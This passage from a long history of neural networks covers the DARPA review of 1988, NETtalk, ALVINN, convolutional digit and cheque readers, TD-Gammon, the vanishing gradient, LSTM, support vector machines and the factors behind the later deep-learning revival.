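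At least three of these did not use backpropagation. The equaliser and the lamp monitor had no hidden units to train, and Nestor used a different learning method. The most successful neural network of 1988 was therefore a product of the first boom, the adaptive filter that Widrow had liked to call a network with one neuron. Backpropagation had had little time to find applications, since the *Nature* paper had come out only sixteen months before the panels finished. But the boom was already well under way by then, so applications of backpropagation can't have caused it.

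The panels measured computers by how many connections they could process per second. Existing simulators managed roughly ten million, while the panels estimated that a fly managed a billion. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". The panels' own survey only partly supports this warning. The applications they examined needed far less speed and memory than simulators already offered, so hardware limited researchers' plans more than their existing work. The panels also admitted that too little was known about how training time would grow with network size, a concern Minsky and Papert shared. If it grew fast, training a large network could take as much time and effort as writing a conventional program.

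Most of the reviewers were not neutral. Many leading proponents sat on the panels, and the applications panel had a member from Nestor. Some sceptics also took part, including Poggio, who was on one panel, and Minsky, who gave a talk called "Progress in Neural Networks?" The reviewers' praise for the field's promise is therefore weak evidence, but their finding that only four applications had reached users is more convincing because it went against their interests.

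### A bet on large networks

Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had commissioned the review, announced the proposed programme at the second San Diego conference in July 1988. According to *EE Times*, he said the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". Craig Fields, the deputy director of research, was more careful. He called the programme a gamble on large networks and said that, without a good theory, DARPA would have to look for evidence in experiments. DARPA expected electronic networks to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years, and *Popular Science* quotes Fields as saying that bees were pretty smart compared with smart weapons.

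Widrow had reportedly wanted to ask for five times the $390 million in the proposal. DARPA approved only the $33 million trial. According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, the money would go mainly to theory, studies of hardware robustness, and comparisons of neural networks with Bayesian classifiers, statistical methods that choose the most probable class. The first tasks were sonar, continuous speech and the recognition of military targets.

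That was a sensible way to answer Feynman's third question, but a poor test of the bet Fields had described. Comparing the networks of 1989 with statistical methods would show whether small networks were competitive, but little about networks a thousand times larger. The field did, however, no longer depend on one agency, the way Rosenblatt had depended on the Office of Naval Research. By 1989 most of the big American funding agencies had neural-network programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments, with West Germany's the largest.

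### NETtalk

The best-known demonstration of the boom was NETtalk, which learned to turn written English into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Terrence Sejnowski liked to play audiences a tape of its progress from babble to recognisable words, and he told a crowd at Columbia University that the computer had taught itself overnight.

The network received seven letters of text at a time and had to produce the phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs stood for features of articulation, such as whether a sound is voiced or where in the mouth the speaker makes it, and the other five stood for stress and syllable boundaries. The program picked the phoneme whose code best matched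 the outputs, then moved the text along by one letter.

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network's 18,629 weights and thresholds on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded speech. The description "taught itself" was an exaggeration, because the training text came with a phonetic transcription matched to it letter by letter. After 50 passes through the training words, the network got 95% of the phonemes right. On the child's next 439 words, which it had not trained on, it got 78%.

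Those percentages are for individual phonemes, not whole words. If errors fell at random, a network that got 78% of phonemes right would get all of a five-letter word right only about 29% of the time (0.78⁵). But many of the network's mistakes were close to the correct sound, such as the "th" of "thesis" in place of the "th" of "these", so the speech was easier to follow than the 29% figure suggests.

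On the 1,000 most common English words, a network with only direct connections from input to output levelled off at 82% accuracy, so a single layer could handle much of the task. With 120 hidden units, the network reached 98%. English spelling is a much better test of backpropagation than XOR, which was chosen because single-layer perceptrons can't solve it.

The network could not have done this by memorising. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, because random changes to the weights did little harm until they were fairly large. The whole network therefore held about 80,000 bits, whereas a 20,012-word dictionary with pronunciations took up nearly two million. After training on the 1,000 common words, the larger network got 77% of the phonemes in that dictionary right, and after five passes through the dictionary it got 90%. In later,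 unpublished experiments, Sejnowski trained a network with an eleven-letter window on 18,000 of the dictionary's words, and it got 92% on the 2,000 left out. The wider window and the larger training set probably both helped.

NETtalk never became a product. Its rival, DECtalk, was a commercial system that looked up common words in a table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. DECtalk was better, but connectionists replied that it had taken about fifteen years to develop and NETtalk a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose research lay behind DECtalk, objected that the part that turned letters into phonemes had taken only three years. The comparison also flattered NETtalk because the voice on its tapes came from DECtalk's synthesiser, which turned NETtalk's phonemes into sound.

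### ALVINN

Steering a vehicle is a harder test than reading aloud, because each mistake changes what the camera sees next. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network, also called ALVINN, that was trained with backpropagation to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had 1,217 input units: 960 for a coarse video image of 30 by 32 dots, 256 for a laser range finder, and one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. It had 29 hidden units and 46 output units. Of the outputs, 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and one carried the road's relative brightness forward to the next image.

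The training target spanned several directions, with a value of 1.00 for the correct one, 0.89 for its neighbours, 0.61 for the next pair, and so on down to 0.10. The network therefore learned that a slightly wrong turn is better than a very wrong one.

Collecting enough photographs of real roads in every kind of light would have taken too long, so Pomerleau wrote a program that generated artificial road images. After 40 training passes through 1,200 of these, the network chose a steering direction within two steps of the correct one about 90% of the time on new artificial images. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

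A hand-written program from another group at the university drove the same course about as accurately as ALVINN and twice as fast, though on a faster computer. That program had taken many months to develop and tune, whereas ALVINN trained in half an hour once the road generator was ready. ALVINN's hidden units also adapted to the training set. A typical unit responded to whole roads in certain positions when all the artificial roads had the same width, but to a single edge of the road when the widths varied. With conventional methods, a programmer would have had to notice the change and write new code.

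*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau later cut the learning time to under five minutes by training the network on a human's driving. This created a problem he had foreseen in 1988. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return there after drifting off.

Forks in the road were another problem. The network's outputs peaked at both good directions, and its choice could switch back and forth between them. It had no map or destination, and its only memory was the one unit for the road's brightness. Pomerleau hoped to add a map later, which would have meant attaching a different kind of program.

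### From postcodes to cheques

At Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun's group applied backpropagation to handwritten digits from US zip codes. Until then, engineers had usually built character readers in two parts. A hand-designed program measured features of the image, such as strokes and loops, and a trainable classifier used them to identify the character. Most of the work went into the first part, and engineers had to redo it for each new problem. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes a single network that learned to do both parts, taking in a size-adjusted image and identifying the digit.

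The network was still small. Karpathy, who rebuilt it 33 years later, reports in *Deep Neural Nets* that it had about 1,000 units and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. With so few examples, a network in which every unit was connected to every pixel with its own weight would probably have fitted the training images but failed on new ones. LeCun's group avoided this by designing a convolutional network, in which each early hidden unit receives only a small patch of the image and many units share the same weights.

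A layer of 64 hidden units spread over a 16-by-16 image needs 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights if each unit has a weight for every dot. It needs 64 × 25 = 1,600 if each unit receives only a 5-by-5 patch, and 25 if all the units also share one set of weights. With shared weights, each unit detects the same feature in a different place, so the network can apply what it learns about a stroke in one corner everywhere else, which Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do.

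LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give a rough formula for why fewer free weights help. The gap between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training set is approximately

k(h/P)^α,

where P is the number of training examples, h is a measure of the machine's complexity, k is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. Collecting more examples makes the gap smaller, and so does reducing h. Sharing weights reduces h, and does so without losing the features that matter for recognising shapes.

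*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported an error rate of 1% when the network could reject about 9% of the digits as too doubtful. Rejection is useful in a sorting office, where a person can read the rejected digits. If rejections and errors fell at random, the network would accept all five digits of a postal code about 62% of the time, and about 5% of the codes it accepted would contain a mistake.

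Reading the amount on a cheque is harder, because the digits touch and nobody has marked where one ends and the next begins. The right half of a badly cut 4 looks like a 1, and the right half of an 8 looks like a 3. The cheque reader of the 1990s tried many possible cuts, scored each piece with a convolutional network, and chose the sequence with the best overall score. LeCun's group trained these stages together to reduce errors on the whole amount. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) gives the system's workload as several million cheques a day in its abstract but only millions a month in its introduction. Even the lower figure means that banks relied on it for routine work, which was not true of NETtalk or ALVINN.

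### Card fraud

Another lasting use was the detection of credit-card fraud. Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, a San Diego start-up that was selling boards for simulating networks in 1989, released a system called Falcon in 1992. It scored card transactions by how suspicious they looked compared with the customer's usual spending. The credit-scoring company now called FICO merged with the firm in 2002 and still sells Falcon. The task suits a network well because customers report charges they didn't make, so banks routinely collect labelled examples, and because a false alarm can be resolved with little more than a phone call.

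### TD-Gammon

All these systems learned from examples that came with the correct answer. Gerald Tesauro at IBM built a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that instead learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned by backpropagation from recorded games between experts and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

Backgammon is hard for ordinary search programs. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. In chess the factor is 30 to 40. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. TD-Gammon's network received a position and estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a double-value win. The program tried every legal move and played the one with the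 best estimate.

The difficulty in learning this way is that the result arrives only at the end, after dozens of moves that may each have been good or bad. This is the credit assignment problem again, spread over time instead of over layers. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a method that treats each estimate as a correction to the one before. If Yₜ is one output of the network at move t, the weights w change by

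Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇Yₜ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, which backpropagation calculates. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. Suppose λ is 0.7 and White's estimated chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.5 after a move. The network then lowers its estimate for the position before the move. It also lowers its estimates for earlier positions, with the correction multiplied by 0.7 for the position one step further back, 0.49 for the one before that, and so on. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

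The network played badly at first, and some games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units that received only the positions of the pieces was as good as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and the program became much stronger than any before it. It played several series against some of the world's best players.

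| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points lost | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, former world champion | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

Forty games with dice are too few to tell whether two players are equal or one is slightly better, and version 2.0 also had help from a short search. The program's effect on human play is more persuasive. For thirty years experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon chose a different move, and after a few leading players tried it in tournaments and did well, slotting almost disappeared.

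Tesauro acknowledged that the game itself had helped a great deal. The dice forced the network to explore positions it would not have chosen and ensured that even random games ended. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which suits a network whose outputs vary smoothly. A player who follows simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" already plays better than a human beginner, so the network had something easy to learn first. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder in all these respects. Other researchers later argued that the network's success owed more to the nature of the game than to the learning method, and by the mid-1990s no other self-taught program had come close to matching it.

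### Where the successes stopped

Correct answers were easy to obtain for all of these tasks. Dictionaries give pronunciations, Pomerleau's road generator produced roads whose paths were already known, and the rules of backgammon determine who has won. Most of what people wanted from AI had no comparable source of correct answers. For example, nobody had a large collection of everyday photographs labelled with their contents, or a simulator that could produce one.

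The networks also computed each answer in one pass from a fixed set of inputs. This works for recognizing a digit or following a bend in the road, but not when the answer depends on something outside the input or on several steps of reasoning. A seven-letter window can't show whether "read" is in the past tense. TD-Gammon played worst in certain endgames, where human experts could find better moves by calculation. Rosenblatt had met a similar limit in 1958, when his perceptron could name an object but couldn't identify which object was to the left of the square.

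Designers still supplied much of the knowledge themselves. They chose NETtalk's articulatory features, the shared weights in the digit readers and the strategic features that lifted TD-Gammon to master level. This supports Minsky and Papert's view that a machine learns quickly only if its structure suits the task. It also meant that success in one task didn't carry over to the next without more design work.

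Other techniques, which Feynman had asked about, usually did about as well as the networks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a network that told undersea cylinders from rocks by sonar with 90% accuracy, comparable to human operators and conventional classifiers, and a vowel recogniser whose error rate equalled that of the best conventional method. DECtalk outperformed NETtalk, and the hand-written road follower did about as well as ALVINN. Only the digit readers and TD-Gammon clearly outperformed their rivals. The main advantage of most of the networks was that they were much faster to develop, which is valuable to a company but would not persuade a researcher to abandon a good conventional method.

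None of these networks had more than tens of thousands of adjustable weights, so they left Fields's bet on large networks almost untested.

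## Why the second boom stalled

In the early 1990s, adding layers to a network, or units to each layer, usually gave disappointing results. The error signal faded on its way back through the extra layers, so the lowest ones hardly learned. Extra units let the network fit its training examples too closely. A rival method then avoided both problems, and by 2000 many machine-learning researchers had switched to it.

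### The vanishing gradient

At each layer on the way back, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's curve, which for the logistic function never exceeds 0.25. Take a chain with one unit per layer in which every weight is 1. One layer below the output unit, the error signal is at most a quarter of its original size. Two layers below, it is at most 0.25² = 0.0625, and ten layers below it is at most

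0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095,

or about one millionth. Even this assumes that every unit sits exactly in the middle of its curve. If the outputs are 0.8 or 0.2, the slope is 0.16, and about one hundred-millionth of the signal is left.

Researchers call this the vanishing gradient. The weights in the lowest layers stay close to their random starting values, so the layers above receive scrambled signals, much as the Mark I's response units did.

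Neither larger steps nor larger weights solve the problem. Larger steps enlarge the changes in every layer equally, so steps big enough for the bottom layer make the weights at the top swing wildly. Larger weights don't help much because they push units towards the flat ends of their curves. Suppose a unit's only input is 1, arriving through a weight w. The error passing back through the unit is multiplied by w times the slope of the curve. This product is 0.20 when w is 1, 0.21 when w is 2, 0.07 when w is 4 and 0.0005 when w is 10. A suitable bias can hold the unit in the middle of its curve, but then any weight above 4 makes the product greater than 1, and the error grows from layer to layer.

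Most networks of the time had only one or two hidden layers. With two hidden layers and weights near 1, the lower one gets at most a sixteenth of the signal, which slows training but doesn't stop it. The problem was far worse in recurrent networks. To train one, engineers treat each time step as another layer with the same weights, so a network that runs for 100 steps is trained as if it were 100 layers deep. Multiplying the signal by 0.9 at each step leaves about 0.00003 of it after 100 steps, and multiplying it by 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

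Hochreiter (1991) worked out this analysis for recurrent networks in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*. A weight's total change is the sum of contributions from all the earlier time steps, and the recent ones far outweigh the distant ones, so the network learns only from recent events.

### One bit of memory

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that learning could be difficult even when a single recurrent unit had to remember just one bit. The first three inputs of a sequence determined its class, the rest were random noise, and the unit had to give the class at the end. At each step, the unit added the current input to w times its own previous output, then applied the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.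 When w is above 1, the unit has a positive and a negative stable state, and small amounts of noise can't push it from one to the other, so there are weights that let it remember the bit.

Bengio and colleagues made the task easier still by letting backpropagation adjust the first three inputs directly. In a real network, other units would have to learn to produce them. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or w started out small, and it became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer.

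With w = 1.25, the stable states are at about 0.71 and −0.71. The slope there is 1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50, and multiplying by w gives 0.62, so a small disturbance shrinks to 62% of its size at each step. This protects the memory from noise. But the gradient measures how a small early change affects the final output, and that effect shrinks at the same rate, leaving less than one ten-thousandth after 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that gradient descent cannot efficiently train a recurrent network that holds information robustly.

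### Long short-term memory

In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) got around the problem with a new kind of unit. An error passes back unchanged through a unit's connection to itself if the unit's slope times the connection's weight is exactly 1. They made the unit pass on its sum unchanged, which gives a slope of 1, and fixed the weight at 1. The unit then keeps its value until something adds to it.

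By itself this didn't work well. The same incoming weight had to let in the one signal worth storing and keep out everything that came later, so training pulled it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight had a similar conflict between using the memory and keeping it from disturbing other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, which are units whose outputs, between 0 and 1, multiply the signals entering and leaving the memory. If s is the stored value and y is what the rest of the network receives, then

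s(t) = s(t − 1) + in(t) × g(t), y(t) = out(t) × h(s(t)),

where in(t) and out(t) are the gates, g(t) is the incoming signal, and h is a smooth curve that keeps the output within limits. Suppose the input gate is 1 at the first step, when g is 0.9, and 0 from then on. The cell still holds 0.9 at step 1,000, and an error arriving at step 1,000 gets back to the first step at full strength. The gates have trainable weights of their own, so the network learns when to store something and when to use it.

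The design, known as LSTM, learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. It had little immediate effect on the field, and the paper suggests why. All its tests used artificial data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also conceded that existing recurrent methods had no clear practical advantage over a feedforward network with a sliding window, such as NETtalk's. They had found that guessing weights at random solved many of the field's test problems, including some of Bengio's, faster than the algorithms proposed for them, so these problems were too easy to show which methods would be useful. LSTM also did not help feedforward networks with many layers.

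### Too few examples

A wide network with one hidden layer largely avoids the vanishing gradient, but it can overfit. With enough free weights, it can learn accidental features of its training examples along with the useful ones, and then it does badly on new examples. In the formula from LeCun's group, the gap between the error on new examples and the error on training examples depends on the network's capacity divided by the number of training examples. A network with ten times the capacity therefore needs ten times as many labelled examples to keep the gap the same.

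Raising a network's capacity also lowers its error on the training set. LeCun and colleagues explain that the error on new examples therefore falls at first and then rises, so an intermediate capacity works best. Engineers could look for that capacity by trying networks of several sizes, or by adding a penalty for complexity to the error that training minimised.

Even the best compromise worked poorly for photographs. LeCun recalls in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* that convolutional networks did acceptably but not well on the standard computer-vision tests, largely because the training sets were so small. One of them, Caltech-101, had roughly 9,000 pictures of 101 kinds of object, or about 90 of each. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, he describes networks with many weights that learned the training set perfectly and then failed on the test set.

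An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a shortage of training examples could reduce a network's accuracy. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, trained a fully connected network with 800 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It got 1.6% of the test digits wrong. They then made extra training images by warping the originals with smooth random distortions, imitating the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. The same kind of network, trained on these as well, got only 0.7% wrong.

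The experiment also suggests that people worried too much about the number of weights. This network had more than 600,000, yet it read 98.4% of new digits correctly after training on 50,000 images, with no distorted copies. The theory of the time couldn't explain why such a large network did so well.

### The support vector machine

The support vector machine, the main rival to neural networks, came from Bell Laboratories, as did the convolutional network. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces it to 1989, when she was in Paris comparing neural networks with older methods that classify a new example by its similarity to known ones. She then joined Larry Jackel's group at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun also worked. There Bernhard Boser programmed an algorithm by Vladimir Vapnik, who later worked under LeCun, and in 1991 Guyon combined the algorithm with what is now called the kernel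 trick.

Like a perceptron, a support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary. The perceptron rule settles for the first boundary that makes no mistakes, whereas an SVM picks the one with the widest margin. With the correct answer tₙ written as +1 or −1, it finds the weights w and bias b that

minimise w₁² + w₂² + …, subject to tₙ(w·xₙ + b) ≥ 1 for every example n.

The margin equals 1 divided by the length of w, so the shortest weight vector gives the widest margin. For AND, the solution is weights of 2 and 2 with a bias of −3, which puts the boundary 0.35 from the nearest examples on both sides. For noisy data, an extra term allows some examples to break the condition, with a penalty.

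This problem is convex, so its error surface is a single bowl with no local minima. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings get the same boundary, whereas two neural networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different boundaries.

A flat boundary can't compute XOR, so the SVM first expands the inputs into a larger set of fixed features, such as products of inputs. Writing out all these features would take far too long, and the kernel trick makes it unnecessary. Training needs only the inner product of two examples' feature lists, which a simple function of the original inputs can supply. For examples x and z with two inputs each,

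(1 + x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2(x₁x₂)(z₁z₂).

The last term adds the product x₁x₂, which is enough to represent XOR as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. With a fourth power and a 256-pixel image, the same trick covers about 186 million features and takes little more computation than adding up 256 products.

A trained SVM classifies a new example x by the sign of

c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + b,

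where K is the kernel, a measure of similarity, and the numbers cₙ are 0 for all but the training examples closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Rosenblatt's formula for the simple perceptron has the same form, except that its measure of similarity is the proportion of association units that two pictures share. The SVM was thus a much better-designed perceptron, and it had the perceptron's basic limit of learning only one layer of weights on top of fixed features. LeCun called such methods "glorified template matching".

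### Why researchers liked it

Vapnik's theory offered guarantees about new examples, and neural networks had none as convincing. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) credits this line of work with the first rigorous foundations for generalisation. One bound from this work applies to data that a boundary can separate. The expected error rate is at most the average value of (R/γ)² divided by the number of training examples, where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin. The same quantity, (R/γ)², limits the perceptron's mistakes. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so an SVM with 186 million features need not overfit if its margin is wide. If the margin is a twentieth of R, 10,000 examples guarantee an expected error of at most 4%.

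LeCun objected that neural networks have bounds too, and that all such bounds, including those for SVMs, are too loose to be useful. In practice, he said, people choose between methods by testing them on examples left out of training. He was right about the practice, but researchers can still learn from a loose bound what to control, and SVM users could see why the margin mattered.

Convenience probably mattered more than theory. An SVM user chose little more than a kernel and a penalty for violations. A neural-network user had to choose the number of layers and units, the starting weights, the step size and how to shrink it, and when to stop. Bugs were also hard to find, because a network whose program calculated the slopes wrongly would sometimes still learn reasonably well, as Simard and colleagues noted. They thought research had slowed because people believed that training a network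 took "arcane black magic". An SVM was the sensible choice for a few dozen noisy measurements, the sort of data statisticians usually handle, because such data had little hidden structure for extra layers to find.

### The contest on digits

Handwritten digit recognition provided the most direct comparison of the two methods. Simard and colleagues collected or measured these error rates on the MNIST test images.

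| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 1998 | 1.6% |
| SVM | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network, 1998 | 0.8% |
| Several convolutional networks combined, 1998 | 0.7% |
| "Virtual" SVM, with shifted copies of key examples | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network, 2003, with shifted and slanted copies | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network, 2003, with smoothly warped copies | 0.4% |

The plain SVM did slightly better than a fully connected network. Neither used information about which pixels were neighbours, so both could have learned just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Convolutional networks have this information built in, and they made about half as many errors as the plain SVM.

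LeCun has said that convolutional networks always held the MNIST record and that SVMs never really beat them. The table doesn't quite support this, since the virtual SVM beat every convolutional network from 1998. But it led by only ten digits in 10,000, and it relied on copies that built some of the same knowledge about images into the SVM. LeCun also recalled that SVMs with a generic kernel fell far behind on harder images, such as faces. The evidence on images therefore never justified abandoning convolutional networks, though it did give people a good reason to drop fully connected ones.

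### Titles and rejections

Researchers abandoned both anyway, at least at the most prestigious meetings. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Mentions of SVMs and of two statistical techniques, Bayesian networks and variational methods, were positively correlated with it.

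Simard and colleagues give no figures, and a correlation doesn't prove prejudice. Neural networks had attracted many researchers in the early 1990s, and papers on the older subject may simply have been weaker. But Platt, one of the three, had also devised a standard method for training SVMs, so the paper wasn't simply a complaint from the neural-network side. People who ran neural-network laboratories did feel that reviewers were against them. LeCun said that papers on convolutional networks were hard to get into NIPS until about 2007, and into the main computer-vision conferences until 2013. Another laboratory head told Deep Dojo about having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared rejection. Such fear can keep a field small even after the original reasons for leaving it have gone.

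### The bets of 1995

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets about neural networks. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with the condition that he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks, and Jackel bet that people would.

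Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and even the later proofs about very wide networks mostly concern training error. As for the other bet, the best published result on MNIST in 2003 came from a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. The bets also show how much both men valued theory. Hinton later argued that the real obstacles were practical: slow computers, small labelled data sets and poorly chosen starting weights.

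### How deep the stall was

LeCun has complained that the machine-learning community abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. That is a fair description of NIPS, but engineers did not abandon them. *Bibliometric Mapping of the Computational Intelligence Field* (Van Eck and Waltman, 2008) counted papers at three large conferences and in three journals, covering neural networks and two neighbouring subjects.

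| Venue | 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| International Joint Conference on Neural Networks | 2,761 | 2,761 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* | 701 | 682 |
| IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation | 960 | 1,629 |

The two conference figures are identical, and both match the printed totals. The neural-network conference published about 550 papers a year throughout the decade when the subject was supposedly dead. But it had stopped growing, while the conference on evolutionary computation, which improves designs by imitating natural selection, grew by 70%. The count also overstates interest in neural networks, because by 2001–05 the SVM was a common topic in these publications too.

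Teaching lagged behind research. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that two of the seven members of Manchester's AI group worked with neural networks in 1994, and that the group's professor listed neural networks among the field's few successes. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a student at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 got one lecture on neural networks near the end of the course and came away thinking they were a backwater.

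Funding is harder to trace because nobody seems to have added up the research grants for neural networks in these years. Commercial use continued, with banks using neural networks to read cheques and detect card fraud. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial character readers used networks trained with backpropagation. Psychologists also kept using backpropagation to model the mind, for which low benchmark error rates mattered little.

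Results kept improving in some areas but not in others. The error on MNIST halved between 1998 and 2003, and LSTM solved problems that no earlier recurrent network could. But apart from convolutional networks, feedforward networks with several hidden layers achieved little beyond toy problems. Rival methods also reached some of the boom's goals first. Continuous speech had been one of the first tasks in DARPA's neural-network programme, yet the dictation software on sale by the end of the 1990s was based instead on statistical models of how one word follows another.

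The second stall was therefore much milder than the first. In the 1970s neural networks had dropped out of the textbooks, and the remaining researchers were scattered individuals with little money. Around 2000 the field still had a large annual conference, a journal and paying customers. But it had lost the interest of the most ambitious machine-learning researchers and their students, and those who remained had lost most of their hope for networks with many layers. A forecaster who counts 1969 and 2000 as equal failures gives the second too much weight.

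## What changed: computing power, data and algorithms

To explain the second stall, Hinton later estimated that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow for tasks like vision and speech, and the labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also tended to start training from weights that were too small, so the error signal died out as it passed back through the network. On this view, backpropagation was the right method, and people gave it up because they mistook practical shortages for a flaw in the idea. Hinton had defended the method for decades and had reason to favour this explanation, but his numbers are specific enough to check.

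### Thousands and hundreds of times

Hinton's diagnosis is more than hindsight, at least for digit recognition, because people who built networks in the 1990s already complained that they lacked data and computing power. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recalled that with about 7,000 postal digits they had been "starved for training data". Their small convolutional network LeNet 1, with about 3,000 free weights, took three days to train on a Sun workstation. LeNet 5, with 60,000, took 20 days. Five years earlier, training it would have taken several months and more digits than they had, so they had never considered building it. They also predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as databases grew.

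His factor of thousands for speed is about right if the starting point is the late 1990s. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, estimated that a processor core of 2010 was at least 20 times faster than those used for the MNIST results of 1998. They gained another factor of 40, for a total of 800, by training on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip made for video games that computes many parts of a picture at once. AlexNet ran on two newer GPUs in 2012, and Understanding AI estimates that these trained a network hundreds of times faster than a processor alone. That looks high, given the measured factor of 40 for one GPU. Based on the two figures, the total gain since 1998 was between 1,600 and perhaps 10,000 times.

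AlexNet trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. That is about 180 times as many images as LeCun's group had in 1989 and about 140 times as many as in Caltech-101, so "hundreds of times" slightly overstates the growth in data.

These ratios measure only how much changed between the stall and the success. Algorithms also changed over those years, so better evidence of what caused the success has to come from experiments that vary one thing at a time.

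### A network from 1989, trained again

Karpathy's reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 digit reader comes close to such an experiment. The original network trained for three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics chip. The original postal digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the old size and used the same number for training (7,291) and testing (2,007). The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on the test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

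Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another. He first switched to a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which penalises a network heavily for giving the correct answer a low probability. He then switched to an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each weight, and after that he added copies of the training digits shifted by up to one pixel. Finally, he introduced dropout and rectified units together. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. Rectified units pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into 0.

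| Set-up | Training digits | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network as rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy | 7,291 | 87 |
| Plus new optimiser | 7,291 | 72 |
| Plus shifted copies | 7,291 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Network as rebuilt | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern techniques | 50,000 | 24 |

Faster hardware alone did not substantially improve accuracy. Karpathy found that training the small network with more passes through the original 7,291 digits made little difference, because it had already learned most of what it could from them.

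Modern techniques and extra data both helped, but the share of the improvement credited to each depends on which is added first, and nothing in the experiment favours either order. Extra data removed 28 mistakes from the old network but only 8 from the modernised one. The techniques removed 50 mistakes with the small training set and 30 with the large one. The shares also depend on how the shifted copies are classified. They account for 29 of the 50 mistakes that the techniques removed, but they are really artificial training examples, and counting them as data would give data most of the credit.

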